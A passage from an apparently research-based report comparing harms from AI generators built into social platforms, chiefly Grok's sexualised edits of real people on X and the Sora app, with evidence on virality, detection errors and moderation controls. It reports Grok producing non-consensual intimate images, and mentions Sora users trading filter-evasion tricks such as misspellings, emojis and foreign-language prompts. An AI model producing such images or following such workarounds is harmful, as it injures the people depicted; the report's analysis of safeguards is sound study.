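If people who lose one source of fakes find another, some of those who used Grok to make fakes in January 2026 would have made them elsewhere, and the raw counts overstate the harm added by building the generator into a social platform. But users of a deepfake forum are more committed than someone who types a reply under a photo because a free tool is there, so perhaps few casual users would have looked for a substitute.

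### Setting the numbers beside Grok's

The table below compares these measurements with the two main estimates for Grok, one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and one from Fontana and colleagues.

| Setting | Harmful share | Harmful volume | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 nudification sites | Nearly everything, by design | Unknown (40.1 million visitors a month) | Unknown |
| MrDeepFakes, to late 2023 | Nearly everything, by design | 42,986 videos posted | More than 1.5 billion views |
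| 4chan request board, early 2026 | 48% of files posted | About 590 items a day | Unknown |
| Grok on X, 29 December–8 January | 65% of images, on a broad definition | About 270,000 images a day | Unknown |
| Grok on X, 19 February–27 March | 3% of image conversations | At least 41 cases a day | Unknown |

Harmful share can't settle anything here, because a nudification site does only one thing.

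By the Center's count, Grok at its peak posted more than 450 times as many sexualised images a day as Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan board a few weeks later. But the Center's count includes swimwear pictures, while Cui and colleagues counted explicit material. In February and March, Grok would have exceeded the board's 590 a day only if Fontana and colleagues' sample caught less than 7% of Grok's public replies, which is possible.

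Nudification sites could have made as many sexualised images as Grok did, even at Grok's peak. At 270,000 a day, Grok would have made about eight million in a month. The 181 sites would match that if a fifth of their visitors made one image each. Nobody has published the real fraction, so the surge on X may have been larger or smaller than the sites' output.

As for exposure, the only real measurement comes from MrDeepFakes, so the comparison that matters most for the case against coupling isn't available.

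Fakes also vary in how harmful they are. Many nudification sites sell full nudity and sex scenes, while the most common edits that Fontana and colleagues confirmed made clothing more revealing or more sexual. But Grok's picture can appear directly under the target's own post, whereas the target may never learn of a fake on 4chan.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would keep the model, the filter, the users and the definition of harm the same, and change only whether the result is public. xAI already runs its generator both ways, publicly in replies on X and privately in the Grok app. But comparing the two directly would be misleading, because people choose which to use and the January restrictions applied only to X. Randomly assigning public or private results, as in the four-group experiment that X could run, would solve this.

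Such an experiment would still miss fakes that the same people make with other tools. If users made 1,000 fakes with Grok's public replies but would otherwise have made 600 elsewhere, the feature added 400 fakes, though a count on X would show 1,000. Monthly traffic to nudification sites around January 2026 would give a rough idea of how many of Grok's fakes replaced ones made elsewhere. If Grok mostly replaced those sites, their visits should have dipped during the surge and recovered once X limited the feature. If visits held steady or rose, most of Grok's fakes were probably additional.

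### The Sora app

The Sora app, which has a feed of only AI-generated videos, launched on 30 September 2025. Within 72 hours, it was the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Users could put themselves in the videos.

Sora users soon made realistic videos of public figures doing outlandish things, among them Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down only after protests from the families' estates and an actors' union. All three men are dead, so a feature that lets people contribute their own likeness could not protect them. The episode also weakens OpenAI's claim that it could stop harmful videos from the start because a single generator supplied the feed, since it had that power and did not use it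 on these videos until outsiders complained.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a deal to bring more than 200 Disney characters to its Sora app, along with a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. By January, downloads had fallen 45%. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, and Sora used a lot of computing power. The Disney deal also ended, before any money had changed hands.

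Advocacy groups, academics and other experts had warned that letting people make videos of almost anything with Sora would spread non-consensual images and convincing deepfakes. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for closing the app. Falling interest and high costs are enough to explain the closure, though the deepfakes may have contributed by provoking complaints and tighter rules. The closure is therefore not evidence that the app was too harmful to run, or that public pressure reliably ends harmful products.

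#### How far the videos spread

No published figures show how many people watched the average Sora video. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examined 254 comments on 41 videos. Many commenters asked for the creator's prompt or for help making something similar, and others accused people of stealing prompts when they remixed a video, so copying was common enough to cause arguments. The study included only videos with at least ten comments and did not measure how many viewers went on to make their own, so the loop gain remains unknown. OpenAI presumably knew how many did, since its remix feature started from an existing video.

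Some commenters traded ways around the filters, such as misspellings, emojis and prompts in other languages. Others told people not to misuse images of real people. Commenters also predicted that Facebook users would take the videos for real once someone removed the watermark. These are guesses, but Sora videos did reach other platforms, and some appear in data from X's Community Notes. OpenAI controlled what its own feed recommended but not how Facebook or X ranked the videos, so an AI-only app becomes something like a separate generator once people download its videos.

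Meta has also combined AI video generation with its social apps in a product called Vibes, but nobody appears to have counted the harmful videos on it.

### One model, two access points

Researchers could also compare the Sora app with the same video model outside it, because developers had access to Sora 2 through a programming interface (API). In November 2025, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, entered only the word "Depression" 50 times in the app and 50 times through the API. Two of them coded all 100 videos by hand.

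In the app, 39 of the 50 videos (78%) moved from distress towards recovery, compared with 7 of 50 (14%) through the API. The app's videos grew brighter as they went on, while the API's stayed about as dark as they began. The app's videos also had three times as much movement and about three cuts each, while the API's averaged fewer than one cut. Most figures were male in the app's videos and female in the API's.

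Flathers and colleagues attribute the gap to the product layers that the app adds to the model. The app and the API share safety checks, but the app adds steps before generation, such as processing the user's prompt, and afterwards, such as watermarking and controlling what the feed shows. The researchers could not look inside the app, so they infer which steps were responsible. The clips also differed in length, at ten seconds for the app and twelve for the API, although two extra seconds would hardly make recovery less likely.

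A gap of 64 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. It shows that the product around a model can greatly change its output on at least one sensitive subject. The app made the videos more hopeful, which may comfort someone who is depressed or may suggest that recovery is quick. Either way, testing the model alone would have misrepresented what the app's users saw.

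But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of coupling, because Flathers and colleagues generated every video themselves from a new account and did not study what the feed promoted or what viewers did next. A similar test with requests for sexualised images of real people would show whether a coupled product refuses more often than the model alone, but not whether the feed adds harm.

### The case that coupling reduces harm

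Someone defending coupling could use much of this evidence. When an abuser tags Grok, everyone can see the request, the account that made it and the resulting picture. The target can find the picture, report it and save it as proof. Researchers can count such pictures, journalists can write about them, and regulators know which company to contact. That company can refuse the request, delete the post, suspend the account and change the generator for everyone.

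Separate tools make each of these steps harder. About 91% of posts on the 4chan board were anonymous. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined accepted cryptocurrency, and 80% of the domains that ISD examined hid their owner's identity. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) sorts the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 kinds, from training datasets to payment processors. A campaign against separate tools therefore needs many companies to act, and removal often doesn't last. 4chan users shared explicit models that Cui and colleagues traced to an archive. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

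X's record after January offers some support. The share of revealing images fell sharply in the first half of that month, and attempts fell as well. Using a keyword search, ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most date from the end of December to 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and about 15,000 in March. The decline is consistent with people no longer asking a tool that refuses them, but press coverage also faded over the same period. ISD concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped complying, but Fontana and colleagues confirmed cases from those same months, so it had not stopped entirely.

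The defence works only if the operator uses its powers promptly, which X did not do in January. Concentrated control also lets one company's decisions increase abuse very quickly. On 4chan, output depends on how many fakes a few dozen volunteers choose to make, so no single decision could have produced hundreds of thousands of images a day.

Visibility can also be part of the abuse. ISD concluded from public requests on X and similar platforms that perpetrators wanted the target to know about the picture and other people to see it, so a public reply is more useful to them than a private file. A victim may reasonably prefer a fake she can find and report to one that circulates where she will never see it, but her colleagues may see a public fake before she does.

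A generator built into a social platform brings hidden abuse into the open only if people use it instead of hidden tools. Grok did not replace nudification sites, and some people clearly used X to find them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes the Grok surge, X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten largest nudification sites, more than any other social platform except YouTube. ISD also found 5,745 direct links on X to commercial nudification sites, some of them posted by coordinated promotional accounts.

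So the defence is right about what an operator could do, and it may be right that a well-run product can draw people away from nudification sites. The evidence from X only partly supports it, because X acted late and its users kept visiting those sites.

### Public replies that check claims

Coupling also has benefits, and the best documented is fact-checking. Anyone who doubts a post on X can ask Grok about it in a reply, and other readers of the thread can see the answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample of Grok conversations, confirmed intimate fakes made up less than 0.1%. The benefit of a fact-check can't be weighed against the harm of a fake nude, but people evidently use the public bot far more often to check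 posts than to make such images.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises work by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore agreed with the professionals nearly as often as they agreed among themselves, which is about the best result this comparison can show. Agreement below 60% suggests, though, that many of the posts were hard to judge.

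Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of "is this true"-style requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared Grok's answers with Community Notes on the same posts. Grok had answered 30,390 requests about 29,294 posts, of which 968 (3.3%) carried a visible note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Community Notes can't display a note that just confirms a post, so of the two, only Grok helps readers who wrongly doubt an accurate post.

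These figures count answers and don't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, and earlier research that Wack and Warren cite found that such answers often reach small audiences. Grok also does worse on fast-moving news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes was circulating.

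Fact-checking requests to Grok are useful even when its answers are wrong, because they show which posts people doubt. The news site Indicator built a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests, because it considers a burst of them a good sign of viral misinformation (*Who gets Grokked the most*). Requests to a private chatbot are not public, so they can't be tracked this way.

The fact-checking benefit supports letting a chatbot answer questions in public threads, but it does little to justify letting it publish edited photos of strangers there, because the operator can offer one without the other. X could keep Grok's public answers and return edited photos privately, without taking anything away from users who ask whether a claim is true.

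## How far AI-generated posts travel

The case against coupling depends partly on how many viewers the average generated post reaches (v in the loop model). Several research teams have compared the engagement of AI-generated posts with that of other posts, but none separated posts made with a platform's own generator from those made elsewhere and uploaded. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to coupled products.

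### Misleading pictures and videos on X

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built a dataset called CONVEX from X's user-written Community Notes. They began with 1.8 million notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, whose writers had marked a post as misleading. They searched these notes for words such as "photo" and "footage" and retrieved the posts the notes were attached to. This produced 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. There are fewer distinct posts than pairs because many posts drew more than one note.

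The researchers sorted the pairs into three kinds: genuine media with a false description (miscaptioned), digitally altered media (edited), and AI-generated media. They first gave each pair a provisional label based on keywords in the note, such as "photoshopped" for edited media. Gemma 3, an AI model that reads text and images, then chose a label based on the post, its media and the note. If the two labels differed, Gemma 3 chose again after being shown the keyword label, and the researchers used the majority of the three answers. AI-generated media made up 16.3% of the image pairs and 12.8% of the video pairs, and miscaptioned media made up most of the rest. When the researchers checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with 91% of the model's labels for images and 87% for videos.

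To measure virality, they added up each post's likes, reposts and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for its format that month, and defined:

virality share = (a kind's share of viral posts) / (that kind's share of all posts in the dataset)

The virality share of a kind of post is its percentage of viral posts divided by its percentage of all posts. A value of 1 means that it goes viral at the same rate as posts overall. Suppose 320 of a month's 2,000 image posts (16%) are AI-generated, as are five of the 20 that go viral (25%). The virality share of AI-generated image posts is then 25 / 16, or 1.56.

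That is also the actual average for AI-generated images across the months. AI-generated videos averaged 1.25. Edited images scored 1.02 and edited videos 1.13, while miscaptioned images scored 0.91 and miscaptioned videos 0.97.

The invented month is close to the real monthly average for images, so a typical month's figure depends on a handful of posts. In the invented month, one more viral AI image would have raised the figure to 1.88, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.25. The average over more than two years is steadier, and AI images and videos scored above 1 in most months. But the measure covers only the top 1% of posts, so a typical AI image may do no better than a typical image of any other kind. It also doesn't adjust for how many followers the poster had.

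Chrysidis and colleagues then compared the kinds of engagement posts drew. They put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale, added the scores for reposts and replies, and subtracted twice the score for likes. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones in both formats, which means that more of their engagement came from likes and less from reposts and replies. A repost shows a post to the reposter's followers, whereas a like spreads it mainly by influencing the ranker. Two posts with the same total engagement may therefore have reached very different numbers of people.

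### Adjusting for who posted

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, also used Community Notes, but they considered account size and had data on impressions, the number of times X displayed a post. Their sample was 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with at least one note that users had rated helpful. They used Gemma 3 to identify posts whose notes described them as AI-generated, and found 6,024 (7.3%).

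On average, the AI-generated posts drew 40% more impressions, 48% more likes and 17% more reposts than the other misleading posts, even though their accounts had fewer followers (an average of about 596,000 against 882,000). Adjusting for followers, account age, verification, topic, tone, format, month and other factors reduced the advantage to 12% for impressions, 19% for likes and 16% for reposts.

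The unadjusted figure is the right one for measuring exposure. AI-generated posts were about 7% of the misleading posts in the sample and drew about 10% of the views. The adjusted figure is a better guide to whether a post does well because AI made it, but holding format constant may remove part of AI's effect. Posts with images drew 30% more reposts than posts without any media, and AI makes it easy to add a striking image.

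Likes outnumbered reposts in this sample by about seven to one. If the same is true of CONVEX, its "viral" posts are mostly those with the most likes.

### LinkedIn, Reddit, Instagram and TikTok

The best evidence on text comes from LinkedIn. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* covers 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. The EditLens detector scored each post from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts drew 1.5% more reactions and comments.

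Comparing posts by the same author is a good way to control for account size, and it was essential here because follower counts were missing for 63% of posts. In that comparison, a post at the top of the scale drew about 16% more reactions than one at the bottom, whereas in the comparison between different authors it drew about 6% fewer.

The same-author effect is small because most posts differ in score by much less than the full scale. Post length accounted for about 60% of the effect, and the scarcity of links in AI-assisted posts accounted for another 34%. With these and other features held constant, the association with engagement was close to zero.

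On Reddit, the results for text and images differ. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 9 million long comments posted from 2022 to 2024 in 51 subreddits (Reddit communities). It counted a comment as machine-written only if a statistical detector put the probability at 99% or more, and compared the scores of those comments (upvotes minus downvotes) with the scores of human-written comments from the same subreddit and month. Machine-written comments scored about as well as human ones, and in a few cases better. The comparison did not adjust for who posted them.

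Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 image posts in five subreddits, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. Their software flagged some images as AI-generated and some posts as misinformation:

| Flags on the post | Average score | Average number of posts in a repost chain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
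| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that misinformation draws the initial attention and that misinformation combined with AI imagery spreads furthest. Their evidence for this is weak. They did not adjust for account size, and the subreddits differ greatly in size and purpose. They also built the chains of posts partly by grouping posts with the same image address, so a chain can consist of people reposting an old picture over many months. Chains flagged for both misinformation and AI imagery lasted about 19 months on average and hardly ever left one subreddit.

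A bigger problem is that the detector probably mistook many ordinary pictures for AI-generated ones. The posts it flagged were on average about 1,310 days old. If the team collected them in 2025, the average post dates from between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before text-to-image generators were widely available. Some of the flagged posts could still be AI-generated, such as older face swaps.

The result on Instagram was the opposite of that on X. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 239,526 images about the US election from April to August 2024 and identified AI images with a detector from OpenAI. After they adjusted for followers, AI images drew fewer likes and comments than other images. Memes drew more, and AI-generated memes got a small additional boost. A meme usually needs a person to choose the picture and write the joke, and Chang and colleagues suggest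 that viewers reward this human contribution.

AI Forensics instead had people identify the AI content on TikTok. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, collected the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #history and #health in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two coders judged each video without seeing its labels or hashtags. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and users sent those videos to others about 1.15 times as often as the rest. The comparison did not adjust for account size.

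| Source | Platform and format | Compared with | Account size | Result for AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | X, images and videos | Other misleading posts | Not adjusted | 1.56 (images) and 1.25 (videos) times their expected share of viral posts |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | X, all formats | Other misleading posts | Adjusted | 12% more impressions, 19% more likes |
| *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* | LinkedIn, text | Same author's other posts | Same author | 1.5% more engagement per 0.1 of AI score |
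| La Cava and colleagues | Reddit, text | Same subreddit and month | Not adjusted | About equal |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Reddit, images | Other posts in five subreddits | Not adjusted | Lower scores, longer repost chains |
| Chang and colleagues | Instagram, images | Other election images | Adjusted | Fewer likes, except a boost for memes |
| Stanusch and colleagues | TikTok, videos | Other top search results | Not adjusted | Shared 1.15 times as often |

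### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. On X, AI images were compared with other misleading posts, most of them genuine pictures with false captions. On Instagram, they were compared with everything people posted about an election, including news photographs of an assassination attempt. An AI image could easily travel further than the posts in the first group but less far than those in the second.

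The way AI helps a post spread depends on its format. AI makes LinkedIn posts longer, and longer posts do better there, but extra length doesn't help someone posting a picture.

Platforms also distribute posts differently. Stanusch and colleagues found far less AI imagery in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's. They suggest this is partly because TikTok often recommends posts by people with few followers. An account that posts dozens of generated clips a day can reach a large audience even if only one of them catches on.

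The Instagram data also end earlier, in August 2024, while CONVEX runs to January 2026 and includes posts made with the much more realistic generators of 2025. Its virality share for AI posts spiked in mid-2024 and mid-2025, so a study of a few months could catch a spike or miss one. Viewers may also tire of generated pictures as they become common, in which case a result from 2024 would be weak evidence about today.

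### What detection errors do to the results

Every study except the TikTok one used software to identify AI-generated posts, and software makes mistakes. Random mistakes usually make a difference look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and get 120 likes each, while the other 900 get 100 each. The software catches 60 of the AI posts and wrongly flags 90 human ones. The flagged posts then average 108 likes and the rest about 101, so a real gap of 20% looks like 7%.

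Published effects are not always too small. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that when a model adjusts for several things at once, even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can push it in any direction. In one of their examples, a classifier of toxic comments was 92% accurate. The data showed a link between a comment's likes and its toxicity when analysed with the classifier's labels, but not with human labels.

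EditLens probably makes systematic errors. It classified 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT's release as "AI-generated", which must be wrong. If those posts were unusually polished, they may have done well for reasons unrelated to AI, and similar posts in the newer data would inflate the apparent benefit of AI. Running the engagement analysis on the old posts would show how large this error is.

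Image detection is harder, and detectors are becoming less accurate as generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from their dataset, half AI-generated and half genuine. The best classified about 70% of them correctly. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Studies that rely on such tools will increasingly misclassify the most convincing fakes as real photographs, and those may be the ones that spread furthest.

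False alarms matter most when AI images are rare. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported that 12% of images in posts about the 2024 US election were AI-generated, based on classification by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o had done very well on a test set, but half of it came from AI image galleries and a collection of AI profile pictures. In the CONVEX test, the newer GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 15% of genuine pictures as AI-generated. A detector with that error rate would report 15% AI images in a feed that had none. GPT-4o may have made fewer mistakes on the election images, but the 12% estimate is uncertain.

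### Posts with notes are not a random sample

Both X studies avoid some of these problems by relying on notes that people wrote, but this creates a different bias because people only write notes on posts they notice. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that contributors tend to check posts from larger accounts with more social influence. A post from a small account probably has to spread unusually far before anyone checks it.

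That could produce the pattern Drolsbach and colleagues found, where AI posts come from smaller accounts yet spread further. Suppose a small account posts 1,000 AI images, of which 990 get 100 views each and ten get 100,000 each. A large news account posts ten misleading clips that get 50,000 views each. Contributors write notes on the ten popular images and all ten clips. Among posts with notes, the AI images average twice as many views as the clips, although the small account's images average only about 1,100 views overall.

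Adjusting for followers removes part of this bias. Some would remain if AI posts must also become more conspicuous than others before someone recognises them as fake. CONVEX provides weak evidence of this, since AI posts get their first note about two hours later than other posts. Drolsbach and colleagues also included only posts with a helpful note. In CONVEX, 36% of AI videos reached enough agreement among raters to settle a note's status, compared with about 30% of other videos, so the restriction probably makes AI posts look more common among misleading posts than they are.

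Neither study provides much evidence about non-consensual intimate images, because notes correct false claims and a fake nude does harm whether or not anyone believes it. The notes also can't be used to identify which pictures came from Grok. They mention Grok more than any other AI system, but often because the writer is citing an answer from Grok that a picture is fake.

Most of these studies also measure engagement rather than views. LinkedIn's data contain reactions and comments but no views or shares. Reddit's score subtracts downvotes, so a post that thousands of people saw and disliked can score near zero. Many people who see a humiliating picture of a colleague will neither like it nor reply. Of the comparisons above, only the impression counts from Drolsbach and colleagues come close to measuring exposure, and an impression shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

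### Three explanations for high engagement

Where AI posts draw more engagement, it may be because people like the content, because the people who make it are better at getting attention, or because the ranking system favours it. Each reason would call for a different response. An operator could correct a ranking system that favours generated posts and limit accounts that mass-produce them, but neither measure would do much to reduce engagement with a picture that people simply enjoy.

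The cleanest evidence that people like AI-generated pictures comes from outside social media, where no ranking algorithm is involved. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), respondents chose favourites from a set of pictures, some of them AI-generated. Of those who chose an AI-generated picture called *Paris Scene*, 96% thought a person had made it, compared with 83% of those who didn't choose it. So people can prefer AI-generated pictures without an algorithm promoting them, at least when they don't realise the pictures are AI-generated. This doesn't show that they prefer such pictures in general.

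In the figures Drolsbach and colleagues report from a live platform, AI posts drew 19% more likes and 12% more impressions. By a rough calculation, that is about 6% more likes per impression. Users' taste for AI posts therefore probably plays some part, but most of the extra likes came with extra views, and this calculation doesn't explain what produced those views.

**Makers of AI posts seek attention.** Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images. The most influential sharers were more likely than others to pay for X Premium and to behave like automated accounts. On TikTok, 121 of the 140 distinct AI videos that Stanusch and colleagues found came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-made. Such accounts can post in bulk and rely on the feed to spread the posts that do well. Studies that start from search results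 or from posts with notes mostly capture those successful posts.

Adjusting for followers controls for an account's size but not its owner's skill. The same-author comparison on LinkedIn is better because it holds constant everything about a person that doesn't change from post to post. But people may use AI on the posts they care about most, and the extra effort would then explain some of the extra engagement.

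Some search and ranking models favour AI-generated items in laboratory tests, but the same may not be true of a live feed. Stanusch and colleagues found no strong link between AI content and a video's position in TikTok's search results. This is mild evidence against favouritism, but they looked only at the top 30 results, so they could have missed an advantage that helped AI videos reach the top 30.

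Ranking is also hard to separate from the other two explanations. A feed that predicts likes will show people more of whatever they like, so a small difference in taste becomes a larger difference in views. Paid accounts may also get extra reach. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, verified accounts drew more impressions than similar unverified ones but fewer likes and reposts, as one would expect if X was promoting their posts. If so, some of the reach that seems to come from Premium subscribers' skill comes from that promotion. On LinkedIn, posts with a link drew 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts, which could mean either that the feed ranks links lower or that readers click away before reacting.

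In CONVEX, AI-generated posts tend to attract likes, while miscaptioned posts start arguments. If X still weighted replies as heavily as it did in 2023, its ranker would promote the miscaptioned posts more, which would count against the idea that it favours AI-generated ones. X's current weights are secret, so outside researchers could learn more by recording the same users' algorithmic and chronological feeds side by side, as Gauthier and colleagues did in 2023, and counting how often AI images from accounts those users follow appear near the top of each. If the algorithm raised AI images more than other pictures with similar numbers of likes and replies, taste and attention-seeking would be poor explanations for the difference.

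## Which stage to control: refusals, checks, ranking limits, labels and removal

An operator that runs both the generator and the feed can intervene at any point between the user's request and the victim's complaint. Even if it knew exactly why generated posts spread, it would still have to choose where to act. Early controls reduce how many harmful images are made, and later ones reduce how many people see them. Outside researchers know more about the later controls because anyone can report a post or show volunteers a labelled picture, but only the operator can change its generator's filter.

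### Refusing the request

When a generator refuses a harmful request, the platform has no output to hide, label or remove. Halving the share of harmful requests that the generator fulfils cuts harmful outputs by at least half, and by more than half where viewers copy one another.

The best evidence from a live platform is the fall in revealing images on X in the first half of January 2026, but the subscriber limit and heavy press coverage in the same weeks make it hard to interpret. The data from Fontana and colleagues can't resolve this because they exclude refusals.

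A generator must accept or refuse a request before the picture exists, and a harmless-sounding request can produce a harmful picture. The operator can also reverse its refusal policy. When Grok resumed generating images that undressed people in late 2025, no outsider could hold X to its earlier policy.

### Checking the picture before publication

A pre-publication check is applied to the finished picture before anyone else sees it. xAI has said since July 2025 that it screens Grok's public text for hate speech before publication.

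The simplest checks search the request for sexual words or the result for nudity. Either would miss much of the abuse that Fontana and colleagues found. They classified 42% of the confirmed conversations as removing clothes or exposing more of the body, and 5% as changing the person into swimwear, so a filter aimed at nudity and bikinis would have covered less than half of the cases. In 28%, the user wanted a particular costume and typically supplied one picture of the person and another of the outfit. The text of such a request gives little indication of abuse, and neither picture has to be sexual on its own.

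Harm can also build up over several edits. Suppose a check scores how sexualised a picture is from 0 to 10 and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 3. A user could take an ordinary photo from 1 to 3, then to 5, then to 7, and the check would allow every edit. A check that compared each result with the original photo would block the second edit, because the score would have risen by 4 in total. Most of the confirmed conversations involved more than one kind of edit, although a user can ask for several in one message.

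Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend a check that uses the earlier post, the request, any attached pictures and the result together to determine whether the edit sexualises a real person. Their own screening is a rough trial of this idea, because their model had all of this information. If X had blocked all 2,643 conversations that the model flagged, it would have stopped the 1,526 that the reviewer confirmed and 1,117 others, which make up 2.3% of the conversations that nobody confirmed as abusive.

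That is a fairly small drawback for stopping nearly all the abuse the researchers knew about. X could reduce it by having people review the flagged pictures, though this would delay publication and expose the reviewers to disturbing material. The trial was easier than real use, since nobody was adjusting their requests in response to the check. No check can determine whether the person in the photo consented.

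### Returning pictures privately

Grok could send edited pictures only to the person who asked for them. That person would have to choose to post each one, and the operator could check it again then, with the request and source photo still on record.

No published experiment has measured what private output would do on a real platform. It should reduce exposure, since some users would never post the result. It might also reduce the number of fakes if, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue concluded, perpetrators want an audience. But it doesn't protect people harmed by the mere existence of a fake, and it hides the abuse from the target and researchers, as the separate Grok app already does.

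### Payment and rate limits

A price deters casual users, which is probably why the January limit to subscribers cut the number of images so much. But the price is the same for harmful and harmless requests, and the people most determined to make fakes may be among the most willing to pay. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who argues from an audit of 43 incidents that the paid tier earned money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. Their data support part of this, since all the abuse they found came after the limit.

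A cap on requests per user might do little about the worst offenders. The nine most active requesters averaged about 34 confirmed cases each over 37 days, slightly less than one a day. The sample missed an unknown number of their requests, but a cap loose enough for ordinary users, say 20 pictures a day, might never affect them. Caps are better suited to slowing a surge in which many people each make a few images.

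### Limits on accounts that repeat abuse

Suspending every user after a first confirmed case would have prevented at most 45% of the cases in Fontana and colleagues' sample. That would still be a large effect for a measure that leaves ordinary users alone. An operator could instead withdraw only the image tool, which would reduce the harm to a user if the decision were mistaken.

The evidence on whether X applies such sanctions is poor. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in which five X accounts posted nude images that the researchers reported as non-consensual. X's rules at the time called for immediate, permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted such material. None of the five accounts received even a notification, but X temporarily suspended five similar accounts that the researchers had reported for copyright infringement.

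xAI began suing users in July 2026. These lawsuits may deter some people, but they come long after the harm and can reach only a few of the users involved.

Suspended users may return under new names, so operators could also track which people are targeted. Fontana and colleagues recommend systems that detect when people repeatedly target the same person. This would protect someone whom many accounts each target once.

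### Exclusion from recommendations

An operator can leave a post up but stop recommending it to strangers. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension ranked hostile political posts lower, which cut the number people saw by 91%.

A ranking limit helps least against a fake that appears directly beneath the target's own post, where friends will see it anyway. The images in Qiwei and colleagues' audit, posted from new accounts with few followers, drew an average of eight views in three weeks, which gives an idea of how small an audience can be without help from the feed. Eight views would be negligible for a false news picture, but a fake nude seen by eight of the target's colleagues would be enough to do serious damage.

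#### Meta's rule of 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook must carry a label, and that it would limit the reach of any that do not (Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Obviously unreal posts, such as cartoons, and images with minimal edits need no label.

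When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it tells the creator and drops the post from recommendations. The creator can add the label to restore the post to recommendations, or ask for a review. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or Page.

Instagram has told accounts that feature an AI-generated person to label their profiles or become "non-recommendable", according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. This rule is much stricter than earlier policy. Meta's earlier guidance did not require labels on images, and when Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label for profiles in May, it said the label would not affect distribution.

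Meta's rule punishes concealment, so a labelled fake picture that humiliates a real person would comply with it, though it may break other rules. The rule is too new to have produced results, and Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it well. Futurism's reviews found that Meta consistently failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Some Meta staff told the Guardian that the company's push towards automated moderation was a mess, which Meta disputes.

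#### Finding the posts to demote

A coupled operator knows which posts its own generator made, but posts made with other tools are harder to identify. Some of these carry hidden signals that show their origin, such as watermarks or signed metadata. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues of how well Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube use these signals. Only 61% of the test uploads that carried standard signals received a label. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in areas the auditors considered risky.

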